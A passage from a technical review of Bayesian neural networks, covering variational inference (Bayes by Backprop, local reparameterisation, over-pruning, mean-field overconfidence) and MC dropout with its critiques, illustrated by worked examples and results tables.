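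But a single model trained on all the data with the best weight decay, here 0.2, also has an error of 0.36, so in this setting averaging only makes up for the wrong amount of regularisation. Sollich and Krogh then added random noise to training, to roughly imitate how a nonlinear network reaches a different solution on each run. With this noise, an ensemble of ten models could do clearly better than the best single model trained the same way.

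### Why the methods fell out of use

The main obstacle to these methods was the computation they required. The Hessian of Hinton and van Camp's 521-weight network has about 271,000 entries, which was manageable. The image classifier that made deep learning popular in 2012 had some 60 million weights, and its Hessian would have $3.6\times10^{15}$ entries. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs the gradient over the whole training set at every small step of the simulated motion, and it takes thousands of steps to produce a usable set of samples. Neal described integration over the posterior as computationally very demanding. Training an ensemble of ten networks took ten times as much computation as training one, at a time when training one was already slow.

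Interest in neural networks also declined in the later 1990s, as other methods, including Gaussian processes, matched them on small data sets and were easier to train. Neal's limit gave researchers a reason to replace the network with the Gaussian process it converges to. For a few hundred examples, computing with that process takes only routine matrix algebra.

Hinton and van Camp's method computes the expected error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and a linear output, because only then can the effect of the noisy weights be calculated using a precomputed table. According to *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, published in 2011, the variational methods proposed until then worked for only a few simple architectures.

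## Variational inference: a distribution for every weight, 2011 to 2015

In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Alex Graves avoided Hinton and van Camp's restriction to one hidden layer by estimating the expected error from random samples of the weights, which works for almost any network. In 2015 a group at Google DeepMind simplified the procedure so that it needed little more than backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradients. Both methods, like Hinton and van Camp's, give each weight a Gaussian with its own mean and width and use variational inference to find the Gaussians closest to the posterior.

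### The evidence lower bound

The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the divergence between $q$ and the posterior directly, because the posterior contains the unknown evidence $p(\mathcal{D})$. But Bayes' rule splits it into parts:

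$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\bigr] + \log p(\mathcal{D}).$$

Rearranging gives

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\bigr).$$

The last term is never negative, so the bracketed part never exceeds the log evidence and is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Because the log evidence does not depend on $q$, any change to $q$ that raises the bound brings $q$ closer to the posterior by the same amount.

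For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten tosses, the log evidence under a uniform prior is $\log(1/1320) = -7.19$. If $q$ is the prior, its divergence from the prior is zero and the expected log-likelihood is −10, so the bound is −10. The gap of 2.81 is the divergence between the prior and the posterior. If $q$ is the posterior, the bound equals the log evidence.

The bound has two competing parts. The expected data fit rewards weights that explain the training set, and the divergence from the prior charges for every weight that moves away from the prior or becomes more precise. Take one weight whose $q$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, under a standard normal prior. By the formula for Hinton and van Camp's cost of a weight, its charge is

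$$\log\frac{1}{0.1} + \frac{0.1^2 + 1^2 - 1}{2} = 2.303 + 0.005 \approx 2.31 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is 1.44 bits. The weight earns its place only if it raises the expected log-likelihood of the whole training set by more than 2.31, which means making the data about ten times as probable.

The same trade-off sets the width. Suppose that the training loss is quadratic in this weight, with curvature $h$, and that the other weights stay fixed. The bound is then highest at

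$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1+h},$$

so a standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to a curvature of 99. A weight that has no effect on the loss has $h = 0$, keeps the width of the prior and costs nothing.

### Adaptive weight noise

Graves trained the means and variances by gradient descent. For each training sequence, the algorithm draws one set of weights from $q$ and computes the loss gradient at those weights. It uses this gradient to update the means. The update for the variances calls for the second derivative of the loss, which takes much more computation, so Graves used the squared gradient instead. This substitute is exact only if the network's probabilities match the data perfectly. Both updates also include the gradient of the divergence, which moves $q$ towards the prior. After each step, a simple formula resets the prior's mean and variance to their best values.

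The test was speech recognition on TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences with phonetic transcriptions. A recurrent network with 139,536 weights was trained on 3,696 sentences and scored by the phonemes it got wrong on 192 others.

| Training method | Phoneme error (%) | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 27.1 | 44 |
| Weight decay | 27.4 | 59 |
| Fixed noise on all weights | 25.4 | 220 |
| Fixed noise, learned prior | 24.7 | 260 |
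| Learned noise for each weight | 23.8 | 384 |

The last two methods needed no early stopping, so they could train on the 184 sentences that the others had to hold out. Some of their advantage may come from this extra data. Graves also found that predicting with the mean weights alone worked well, which suggests that much of the gain came from the effect of the noise on training rather than from averaging many networks at test time.

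Graves attributed the absence of overfitting to compression. The bound, with its sign reversed, is Hinton and van Camp's message length, and the best network's message took 0.286 of the bits a plain code would need for the training labels. A network that compresses the labels this much must have found regularities in them. Blier and Ollivier (2018) tested this reasoning on deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. The networks compressed their training data, but variational methods gave "surprisingly poor" message lengths even though they minimise that quantity. Simple incremental codes, in which a network trained on the first part of the data helps to encode the next, did far better. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the poor bounds might explain why variational networks had performed rather weakly in practice.

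### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, removed the bias in Graves's gradients by changing how they drew the weights. Their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, stores a mean $\mu$ and a number $\rho$ for each weight, and sets the standard deviation to $\sigma = \log(1+e^{\rho})$ so that it is always positive. One training step goes as follows:

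1. Draw a noise value $\epsilon$ from a standard normal for each weight.
2. Shift and scale it into a weight, $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = -0.5$, the weight is 0.95.
3. Compute the loss $f = \log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$, which is a one-sample estimate of the negative bound.
4. Compute the gradients
$$\Delta_\mu = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu}, \qquad \Delta_\rho = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{\epsilon}{1+e^{-\rho}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}.$$
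5. Move $\mu$ and $\rho$ a small step against their gradients.

All the randomness now comes from $\epsilon$, which does not depend on $\mu$ or $\rho$, so ordinary backpropagation can pass through the sampling step. The factor $\epsilon$ in $\Delta_\rho$ lets the algorithm learn the width of the distribution. If the loss rises on both sides of the mean, the gradient tends to have the same sign as the noise, so their product is positive on average and the step narrows the distribution. Where the loss is flat, the product averages zero and the divergence term widens the distribution towards the prior.

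In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, so the divergence has to be divided among the batches of an epoch. The obvious choice is to divide it equally, but Blundell and colleagues preferred to put most of it on the first few batches, so that the data mainly determine the later updates.

The sampled loss needs no formula for the divergence, which allows priors other than a Gaussian. Blundell and colleagues used a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero, one wide and one very narrow. They kept the prior fixed during training because learning it made results worse. A learned prior has few parameters, so it quickly adapts to the poor initial weights and then keeps the weights near those values.

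They compared the method with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Both were tested on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. All networks had two hidden layers and trained on 50,000 digits, with another 10,000 for choosing settings and 10,000 for the test.

| Units per layer | No regularisation | Dropout | Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior |
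|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.83% | 1.51% | 1.82% | 1.36% |
| 800 | 1.84% | 1.33% | 1.99% | 1.34% |
| 1,200 | 1.88% | 1.36% | 2.04% | 1.32% |

The best Bayesian network misclassified only one fewer test digit than the best dropout network, so the two are fairly considered tied. The comparison now matters only as history, since other kinds of network already did much better on MNIST. The column for the Gaussian prior is more instructive, because most later work has used that prior. Those networks did no better than unregularised ones at 400 units and got worse as they grew.

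Blundell and colleagues also used the weight uncertainty to guide an agent that chose which mushrooms to eat. Eating an edible mushroom earned a reward of 5, while eating a poisonous one led to a loss of 35 half the time. Before each choice, the Bayesian agent sampled weights from $q$ and acted on the resulting predictions, so it tried mushrooms it was unsure about. It soon chose almost perfectly. An ordinary network that always took the option with the best predicted reward ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps.

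### Gradient noise and its cost

Bayes by Backprop doubles the number of parameters, and Blundell and colleagues found each step about twice as slow as a dropout step. Gradient noise was a greater obstacle. All the examples in a batch use the same sampled weights, so the noise in their gradients is correlated, and a larger batch doesn't average it away. Drawing separate weights for each example would remove the correlation, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would then need a million random numbers per example.

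Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, observed that the weights affect the loss only through the sums that enter the next layer's units. If the weights are independent Gaussians, each sum is Gaussian too. For inputs $a_i$ and weights with means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$,

$$b \sim \mathcal{N}\Bigl(\sum_i a_i\mu_i,\; \sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2\Bigr).$$

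With inputs 1 and 2, weight means 0.5 and −0.3, and weight standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2, the weighted sum $b$ has mean −0.1 and variance $0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17$. The algorithm can draw $b$ directly, which takes a thousand random numbers per example instead of a million.

On an MNIST network after ten epochs, the trick cut the gradient variance in the top layer from 49,000 to 7,800. An epoch took 7.4 seconds, against 1,635 seconds with separate weights for each example. The noise remained a burden, however. After 100 epochs the variance was still about 20 times that of a network without noise. (A recent optimiser called IVON obtains the widths at close to the cost of ordinary training.)

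### Over-pruning

A richer family of distributions allows a higher bound, but it need not give better predictions. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) fitted networks with 50 hidden units to six small regression data sets. For the weights, they compared a Gaussian with a fixed width, the usual mean-field Gaussian with learned widths, and a Gaussian that also learned correlations within each layer. On the Boston housing data, the simplest family did best, with a test NLL of 2.54 for the fixed width, 2.62 for learned widths and 2.89 for learned correlations. The fixed width gave the most consistent results across the six sets, though learned widths did slightly better on two of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the correlated family, which could not use the local reparameterisation trick.

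Trippe and Turner found that training the mean-field network on the Boston data had in effect removed 39 of its 50 hidden units. Each of these units had an outgoing weight fixed near zero with little uncertainty, and all its incoming weights had returned to the prior. The bound's penalty for precise weights explains why. The Boston data have 13 inputs, so if each incoming weight adds 2.31 nats to the penalty, a working unit's incoming weights alone add about 30 nats. Pinning the unit's one outgoing weight at zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds 4.1 nats and lets the incoming weights return to the prior, where they add nothing. The bound therefore favours removing the unit unless it improves the fit by more than the difference.

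Trippe and Turner checked that poor optimisation was not to blame by drawing data from a network with known weights and starting training at those weights. Many units still vanished, though fewer with more data. With five data points, the posterior over the outgoing weights should be wide, but the fitted distributions for most of them were concentrated at zero. The training loss also rose late in training, which is a sign of underfitting. Blundell and colleagues could delete 95% of a network's weights while raising its MNIST error only from 1.24% to 1.29%, and counted this as a strength. Trippe and Turner regard the same redundancy as a symptom of over-pruning.

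### Too much confidence between clusters of data

The mean-field assumption of independent weights also distorts the predictions. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights but not their difference, with a curvature of 99 along each weight and a standard normal prior. In the true posterior, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71, because one can rise as the other falls. The best-fitting independent Gaussians have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Their uncertainty about the sum is roughly right, but they wrongly imply that the data also determine the difference.

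Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved what this does to a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a point $r$ between them that is closer to the origin than either. Under any independent Gaussian distribution over the weights,

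$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

If the network is certain to within 0.1 at two clusters of data, it can be uncertain by at most 0.14 in the gap, however wide the gap is. The main step of the proof is short. With the first layer held fixed, the output variance is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[v_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where $v_i$ are the output weights, $b$ is the output bias, $\psi$ is the ReLU and $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the input. Each term is a convex curve, so their sum is convex and cannot bulge upward between two low points. Correlated output weights would add negative terms that allow such a bulge.

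The true posterior does have the uncertainty that the mean-field approximation lacks. Foong and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a network with 50 hidden units and a dataset with two clusters, and compared the result with exact inference in the Gaussian process that the network approaches as it widens. The two methods agreed closely, and both were far less certain between the clusters than at them. The mean-field network was as confident between the clusters as at them.

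Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, replied that the independence assumption becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper. A deep network multiplies weights from successive layers. The products $ab$ and $ac$ share the factor $a$, so they vary together even if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent. Several layers of independent weights can therefore act like one layer with correlated weights, so Farquhar and colleagues recommended deeper networks over complicated distributions. In partial support, Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers of sufficient width, independent Gaussians can approximate any continuous mean function together with any continuous variance function.

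Training does not always find such a distribution. In Foong and colleagues' experiments, deeper mean-field networks were still often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters. When the researchers started training from a distribution with the right uncertainty, maximising the bound destroyed that uncertainty, which suggests that the bound itself is part of the problem. The two groups disagree partly because they used different tests. Farquhar and colleagues looked at accuracy on large image benchmarks and at how well Gaussians matched samples of the weights, while Foong and colleagues compared predictions with exact inference on small regression problems.

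The overconfidence can be harmful when an algorithm uses uncertainty to choose its training data. Foong and colleagues started with five examples from a data set on ship engines and added 50 more, each time choosing the one with the most uncertain prediction. With exact inference in the Gaussian process, this cut the test error to 0.04, against 0.12 for randomly chosen examples. For the mean-field network with one hidden layer, choosing examples this way raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, hardly better than always predicting the average. With four hidden layers, the errors were 0.31 and 0.32, so the choice of method made almost no difference.

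### Wide networks that ignore the data

Neal had argued for wide networks because he trusted the posterior to prevent overfitting. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved that this advice can fail under the mean-field approximation. They considered networks of any depth with Gaussian noise on the targets and an odd activation function ($\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$), such as tanh. As the width grows with the data set fixed, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior, while the true posterior continues to fit the data.

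For one hidden layer of $M$ units and inputs of dimension $D$, the argument has two steps. An odd activation averages to zero when its incoming weights have mean zero, so the network can produce a nonzero average output only by moving the means of both layers away from zero. The divergence charges half the square of every mean, and this limits the average output:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]\bigr| \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{M}}\Bigl(1 + \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{D}}\Bigr)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

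The optimal $q$ must also do at least as well on the bound as the prior does. Its divergence from the prior therefore cannot exceed its improvement in fit over the prior, which for a fixed data set has an upper limit that does not depend on $M$. If that limit were 10 nats and $\lVert x\rVert = \sqrt{D}$, a network with a million hidden units could have an average output of at most 0.04.

Coker and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical limits are too loose for networks of ordinary size, but the effect appears at much smaller widths in experiments. With two training targets of −1 and +1, networks with more than about 1,000 units had average outputs within roughly 0.01 of zero. The theorem does not hold for ReLU networks, and Coker and colleagues constructed a data set that a very wide ReLU network does fit. On their other data sets, though, ReLU networks also fitted worse as they widened.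 The theorem holds for networks of any depth, which weakens the argument that mean-field distributions can be good enough in deep networks. Good mean-field distributions may exist for a deep network without being the ones that maximise the variational bound.

### Scaling down the divergence

Practitioners had already found a remedy by trial and error. They multiply the divergence by a factor $\lambda$ below 1:

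$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(w)\bigr).$$

One variant of Kingma and colleagues' method divided the divergence by three, and it seemed to prevent underfitting and beat all the other dropout methods they tested. Coker and colleagues suggest that such scaling may work by offsetting the excessive pull towards the prior that they analysed. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) gave a more specific rule for two-layer networks. As the number of neurons grows, data fit and divergence stay in balance only if the divergence is rescaled according to the ratio of observations to neurons.

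The drawback is that this changes what the method approximates. Dividing the whole expression by $\lambda$ shows that it is the ordinary bound for a data set in which every example appears $1/\lambda$ times. With $\lambda = 1/3$, 1,000 examples count as 3,000, and the standard deviation of the weight with curvature 99 falls from 0.1 to 0.058. The fit improves, but the weight distributions become narrower than the data and prior justify. Researchers call a related adjustment to the whole posterior "lowering its temperature".

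### A comparison with ensembles on atomic energies

Variational networks are still used where data are hard to obtain. Materials scientists train networks to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, because computing it from quantum mechanics is slow. They also need to know when a prediction is unreliable, so they can run the slow calculation for that arrangement and add it to the training set. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) compared variational networks with an ensemble of ten independently trained networks on 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide. Each network had two hidden layers of 15 units and about 2,700 weights.

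Two of the variational methods used mean-field Gaussians but reduced gradient noise differently. One used local reparameterisation, and the other used Flipout, which randomly flips the signs of the weight noise separately for each example. The radial method draws a random direction and a random length for the weight noise, which makes the weights depend on each other. Farris and colleagues trained every model five times on 6,330 structures and five times on 1,265, and tested them all on the same 781. Errors are in electronvolts per atom. The NLL can be negative because it uses probability densities, and lower is better.

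| Method | Mean error, all data | NLL, all data | Minutes, all data | Mean error, 20% of data | NLL, 20% of data | Minutes, 20% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 0.005 | −4.65 | 350 | 0.023 | −3.67 | 40 |
| Local reparameterisation | 0.014 | −3.44 | 3,030 | 0.033 | −2.79 | 93 |
| Flipout | 0.017 | −3.24 | 1,133 | 0.031 | −2.83 | 320 |
| Radial | 0.019 | −0.93 | 1,086 | 0.046 | −2.15 | 409 |

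The ensemble had the lowest mean error and NLL in both settings and took the least time, even counting all ten training runs. Its predicted uncertainty also tracked its errors better. On the smaller training set, it explained 59% of the variation in the errors, against 30% to 35% for the variational networks.

Farris and colleagues conclude that the ensemble did best on nearly every measure, but their small-data results are more mixed. There, the two mean-field methods had a lower root mean squared error than the ensemble (0.075 against 0.082), though the difference is within the variation between runs. The radial network had the lowest calibration error, 0.06 against 0.10 for the ensemble. The ensemble had about five times as many trainable parameters as a mean-field network, and all training ran on a single processor core, where sampling is especially slow.

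The evidence lower bound also worked poorly for choosing settings. When Farris and colleagues used the bound on validation data to choose the prior width and learning rate, the uncertainty estimates became unstable, so they switched to squared error. MacKay had hoped that the evidence would let researchers choose such settings without held-out data, but these variational networks needed held-out data both to choose settings and to decide when to stop training.

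## MC dropout: switching off units at test time, 2015 to 2021

By 2015 many practitioners were already training with dropout, a form of random noise that takes less computation than the learned weight noise of variational networks. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto introduced it in 2012 to reduce overfitting. For every training example, dropout switches off each unit with probability $p$ by setting its output to zero, and backpropagation adjusts only the weights that the remaining units used. At test time all units stay on and their outgoing weights are multiplied by $1-p$, so the next layer receives the same input as it did on average during training.

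### Why dropout reduces overfitting

The last layer of a network with a numerical output shows the effect. Let $a_j$ be the output of hidden unit $j$, $w_j$ its weight, and $v_j = (1-p)w_j$ the shrunken weight for testing. Each unit has a random switch $z_j$, which is 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the switches, the squared error on one example is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl(y - \sum_j w_j z_j a_j\Bigr)^2 = \Bigl(y - \sum_j v_j a_j\Bigr)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j v_j^2 a_j^2 .$$

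The first term is the error of the test-time network, and the second penalises large contributions from single units. With $p = 0.5$, one unit that contributes 1 to the output adds 1 to the loss, while ten units that contribute 0.1 each add only 0.1. Training therefore favours networks in which many units each contribute a little, so a unit that has fitted noise in a few examples has little influence on the output. The penalty applies to every example, so its total grows with the size of the data set, whereas the penalty from a Gaussian prior does not.

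### Averaging over random passes

Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge proposed leaving the random switches on when the network makes predictions. In MC dropout (MC stands for Monte Carlo), the network processes the same input $T$ times with fresh switches each time. If pass $t$ gives the output $f_t(x)$, the predictive mean and variance are

$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x), \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(y) = \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)^2 - \hat\mu(x)^2 ,$$

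where $1/\tau$ is the variance of the noise in the data. If five passes give 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.6, the mean is 2.0 and the variance between passes is 0.08. With a noise variance of 0.04, the total is 0.12, a standard deviation of 0.35. A classifier averages its probabilities over the passes instead. Ten passes often give a reasonable estimate, according to Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*.

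### Dropout training as variational inference

Researchers were already averaging over dropout passes before Gal and Ghahramani's work. Gal and Ghahramani gave a four-step argument that this average approximates a Bayesian one, and that ordinary dropout training already fits the approximate posterior.

1. Start from a deep Gaussian process, a stack of layers that are each a Gaussian process. By Neal's limit, such a layer behaves like infinitely many hidden units with random Gaussian weights. Replace it with a finite number of units, which gives a Bayesian neural network whose weights have a prior of mean 0 and variance $1/l^2$.
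2. Choose the approximate posterior $q$. Each unit has a trained vector $m$ of outgoing weights, and $q$ keeps this vector with probability $1-p$ or replaces it with zeros.
3. Maximise the evidence lower bound. Its data term is an average over $q$, and one random draw of the switches per example estimates it without bias. Dropout training makes exactly this draw.
4. Work out the divergence from the prior. Up to a constant, the charge for one unit is
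$$(1-p)\,\frac{l^2}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

With $p$ fixed, only the first term depends on the weights, and it is ordinary weight decay. After division by $\tau$ and the number of examples $N$, the objective is the usual dropout loss with a decay strength of

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2\tau N}.$$

The equivalence therefore ties the weight decay to the assumed noise, so choosing $\lambda$, $p$ and $l$ also fixes $\tau$. It also requires dropout before every layer of weights. Many image classifiers use dropout only before the last layer, and in these all the earlier weights count as point estimates.

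### The early results

Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on ten regression data sets, using small networks with one hidden layer. They compared it with Graves's variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), a Bayesian method that passes approximate distributions through the network instead of samples. Four of the data sets show the range of results, with error measured as root mean squared error.

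| Data set | Error, Graves | Error, PBP | Error, MC dropout | NLL, Graves | NLL, PBP | NLL, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 2.57 | 2.46 |
| Concrete strength | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 | 3.39 | 3.16 | 3.04 |
| Protein structure | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.89 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 3.43 | 1.63 | 1.55 |

MC dropout had the lowest NLL on all ten sets and the lowest or joint lowest error on all but the yacht data. Dropout explains only part of this result. The networks were so small that the dropout rates were only 0.05 and 0.005. On the Boston data, the same network, well tuned but without dropout, reached an error of 3.07 and an NLL of 2.59, which was close to PBP and far better than Graves's method.

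The other experiments were illustrations. On about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, an ordinary dropout network extrapolated to an implausible value with high confidence. MC dropout's mean prediction was equally poor, but it had a wide uncertainty band. As an image of a 1 was rotated, an MNIST classifier labelled it a 1, then a 5, then a 7, and around the change the probabilities from 100 passes covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. In a simple simulated world, an agent chose each action from a single dropout pass, much as Blundell and colleagues' mushroom-eating agent had sampled its weights. It reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by making occasional random moves took 175. After about 1,000 batches, the dropout agent seemed to stop improving because it was still sampling random moves.

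The method spread quickly because it adds no parameters, leaves training unchanged and works on networks already trained with dropout. The $T$ passes can run in parallel, so Gal and Ghahramani describe the running time as constant. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that devices with limited resources may not be able to run the passes in parallel, which makes the method clearly slower than a single prediction.

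### A spread that more data does not reduce

In 2016 Ian Osband, a reinforcement learning researcher, objected that the spread of dropout predictions need not shrink as data accumulate. One weight is enough to show it. If dropout keeps a weight $w$ with probability $1-p$ and otherwise sets it to zero, its mean is $(1-p)w$ and its variance is

$$(1-p)w^2 - (1-p)^2w^2 = w^2\,p(1-p).$$

The formula for a weight's spread under dropout does not include the number of training examples. For example, if a weight has to predict a constant from measurements with noise variance 1, and training settles on $w = 0.5$, dropout with $p = 0.5$ gives it a standard deviation of 0.25. Under a standard normal prior, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ measurements. This is 0.30 after ten measurements, close to the dropout value, but 0.01 after 10,000, when the dropout value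 is 25 times too large.

For whole networks, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that repeating every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because the average loss stays the same and training arrives at the same weights. They admit the result is somewhat contrived, since real new data are not copies and do change the weights. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) also warns that the dropout rate leaves the uncertainty effectively "fixed in advance".

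What the spread does follow is the size of the activations. In a network with one hidden layer and dropout on its units, the variance between passes is

$$p(1-p)\sum_j w_j^2\,a_j(x)^2 .$$

ReLU outputs grow without limit as the input moves away from the data, so the band widens. Tanh outputs level off, and the tanh network's band stayed bounded in the carbon dioxide experiment. With ReLU units, the variance cannot peak between two clusters of data, for the same reason that Foong and colleagues gave for mean-field networks.

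### Learned dropout rates

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accepted the criticism of fixed rates. A network with a fixed rate can lower its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, but shrinking them can worsen the fit to the data. *Concrete Dropout* therefore trains the rate along with the weights. The entropy term $H(p)$, which is constant when the rate is fixed, favours rates near 0.5, while the data term pushes them towards zero, more strongly with every example.

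An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth one. With a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and a temperature $t$ of 0.1, the degree to which a unit is off is

$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\Bigl[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\Bigr]\right).$$

For $p = 0.1$, a draw of $u = 0.95$ gives 0.999 and a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives almost 0. The switch is therefore nearly binary, but gradients can still reach $p$.

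On synthetic data, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 with ten examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. On the regression benchmarks, the input layer's rate always dropped to nearly zero. After a final refit of the noise level, the method did about as well as hand-tuned dropout on nine of the regression sets. The method also removes the need to search for good rates, which can take weeks for large vision models.

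Shrinking is not the same as shrinking at the right speed, as Osband and colleagues note. The single weight again makes the point. If its $N$ targets average $\bar y$, the objective has its minimum at

$$\log\frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{N^2\bar y^2}{2(N+1)} .$$

With $\bar y = 0.5$, ten examples give a learned dropout rate of $p = 0.24$ and a standard deviation of 0.19, while the exact posterior value is 0.30. A hundred examples give $p = 0.000004$ and a standard deviation of 0.001, which is a hundred times smaller than the exact 0.10, whereas the fixed rate made the weight too uncertain. Real networks spread their predictions over many units, so their learned rates fall far more slowly, but the resulting uncertainty is still not guaranteed to match the posterior.

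### Is the approximation Bayesian?

Some critics doubted the derivation itself. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) partly concerns a related method by Kingma and colleagues, which multiplies weights by Gaussian noise and learns the noise level. That method uses a prior proportional to $1/|w|$, the only one for which the divergence does not depend on the mean weights. This prior gives the same mass to the range from 0.01 to 0.1 as to the range from 0.001 to 0.01, and so on towards zero, so its total mass is infinite. The posterior's total mass is also infinite, because a typical network still gives the data a nonzero probability when a weight is zero, so the posterior is not a probability distribution. Cutting the prior off at a smallest and largest weight doesn't help either, because the result depends on how the cut-offs move outward. In an example with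 one weight and one observation, the posterior mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity. Hron and colleagues conclude that the method is a form of penalised training, which may work well but has no Bayesian protection against overfitting.

Hron and colleagues found a different fault in ordinary dropout. The approximate posterior puts all its probability on isolated points, and a Gaussian prior gives any single point a probability of zero, so the divergence in step 4 is undefined. Gal and Ghahramani had replaced each point with a very narrow Gaussian. Hron and colleagues proved that this gives a well-defined objective, with the same gradients as dropout training, if one subtracts a constant that grows to infinity. However, the objective is no longer a lower bound on the evidence, which may explain why practitioners have to set the prior width by trial on held-out data.

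Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that it is not. They fitted a model with ten weights whose exact posterior has a formula. Dropout can represent only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ settings of those weights, none of which was the true one, so it gave the true weights zero probability and its divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 3.2 for a mean-field Gaussian. This test is too strict, since any finite collection of networks fails it, even an ensemble that predicts well. They also observed a more serious problem. All the settings are copies of one trained weight vector with some entries set to zero, so the dropout distribution has many peaks by design, even when the true posterior has only one. They suggested reading dropout as a changed model, in which every weight has an on/off switch whose probabilities are not learned from the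 data. Gal's 2016 thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, had also linked dropout to a model of this type, with a prior that has a spike at zero.

Defenders of MC dropout could point to *On the Importance of Strong Baselines* (Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal, 2018), which found that many papers had compared new methods, trained until they converged, with an MC dropout baseline trained for a fixed number of steps. This was a large handicap, since in the original MC dropout experiments, training ten times longer cut the error on the yacht data from 1.11 to 0.72, below PBP's 1.02.

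### What averaging adds to training with dropout

None of these arguments affects dropout as a training method, and most of its benefit against overfitting comes from training. Gal and colleagues separately measured the effects of training with dropout and averaging predictions at test time, in a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. The score is the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions.

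| Network | One pass, all units on | Average of random passes |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 65.8 | – |
| Dropout, rate 0.2 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Learned rates | 67.2 | 67.4 |

Training with dropout added 1.3 points, and averaging passes at test time added 0.1 to 0.2. In a linear network, averaging the passes would give exactly the same prediction as a single pass with scaled-down weights. The argument for MC dropout therefore depends more on its uncertainty estimates than on its accuracy.

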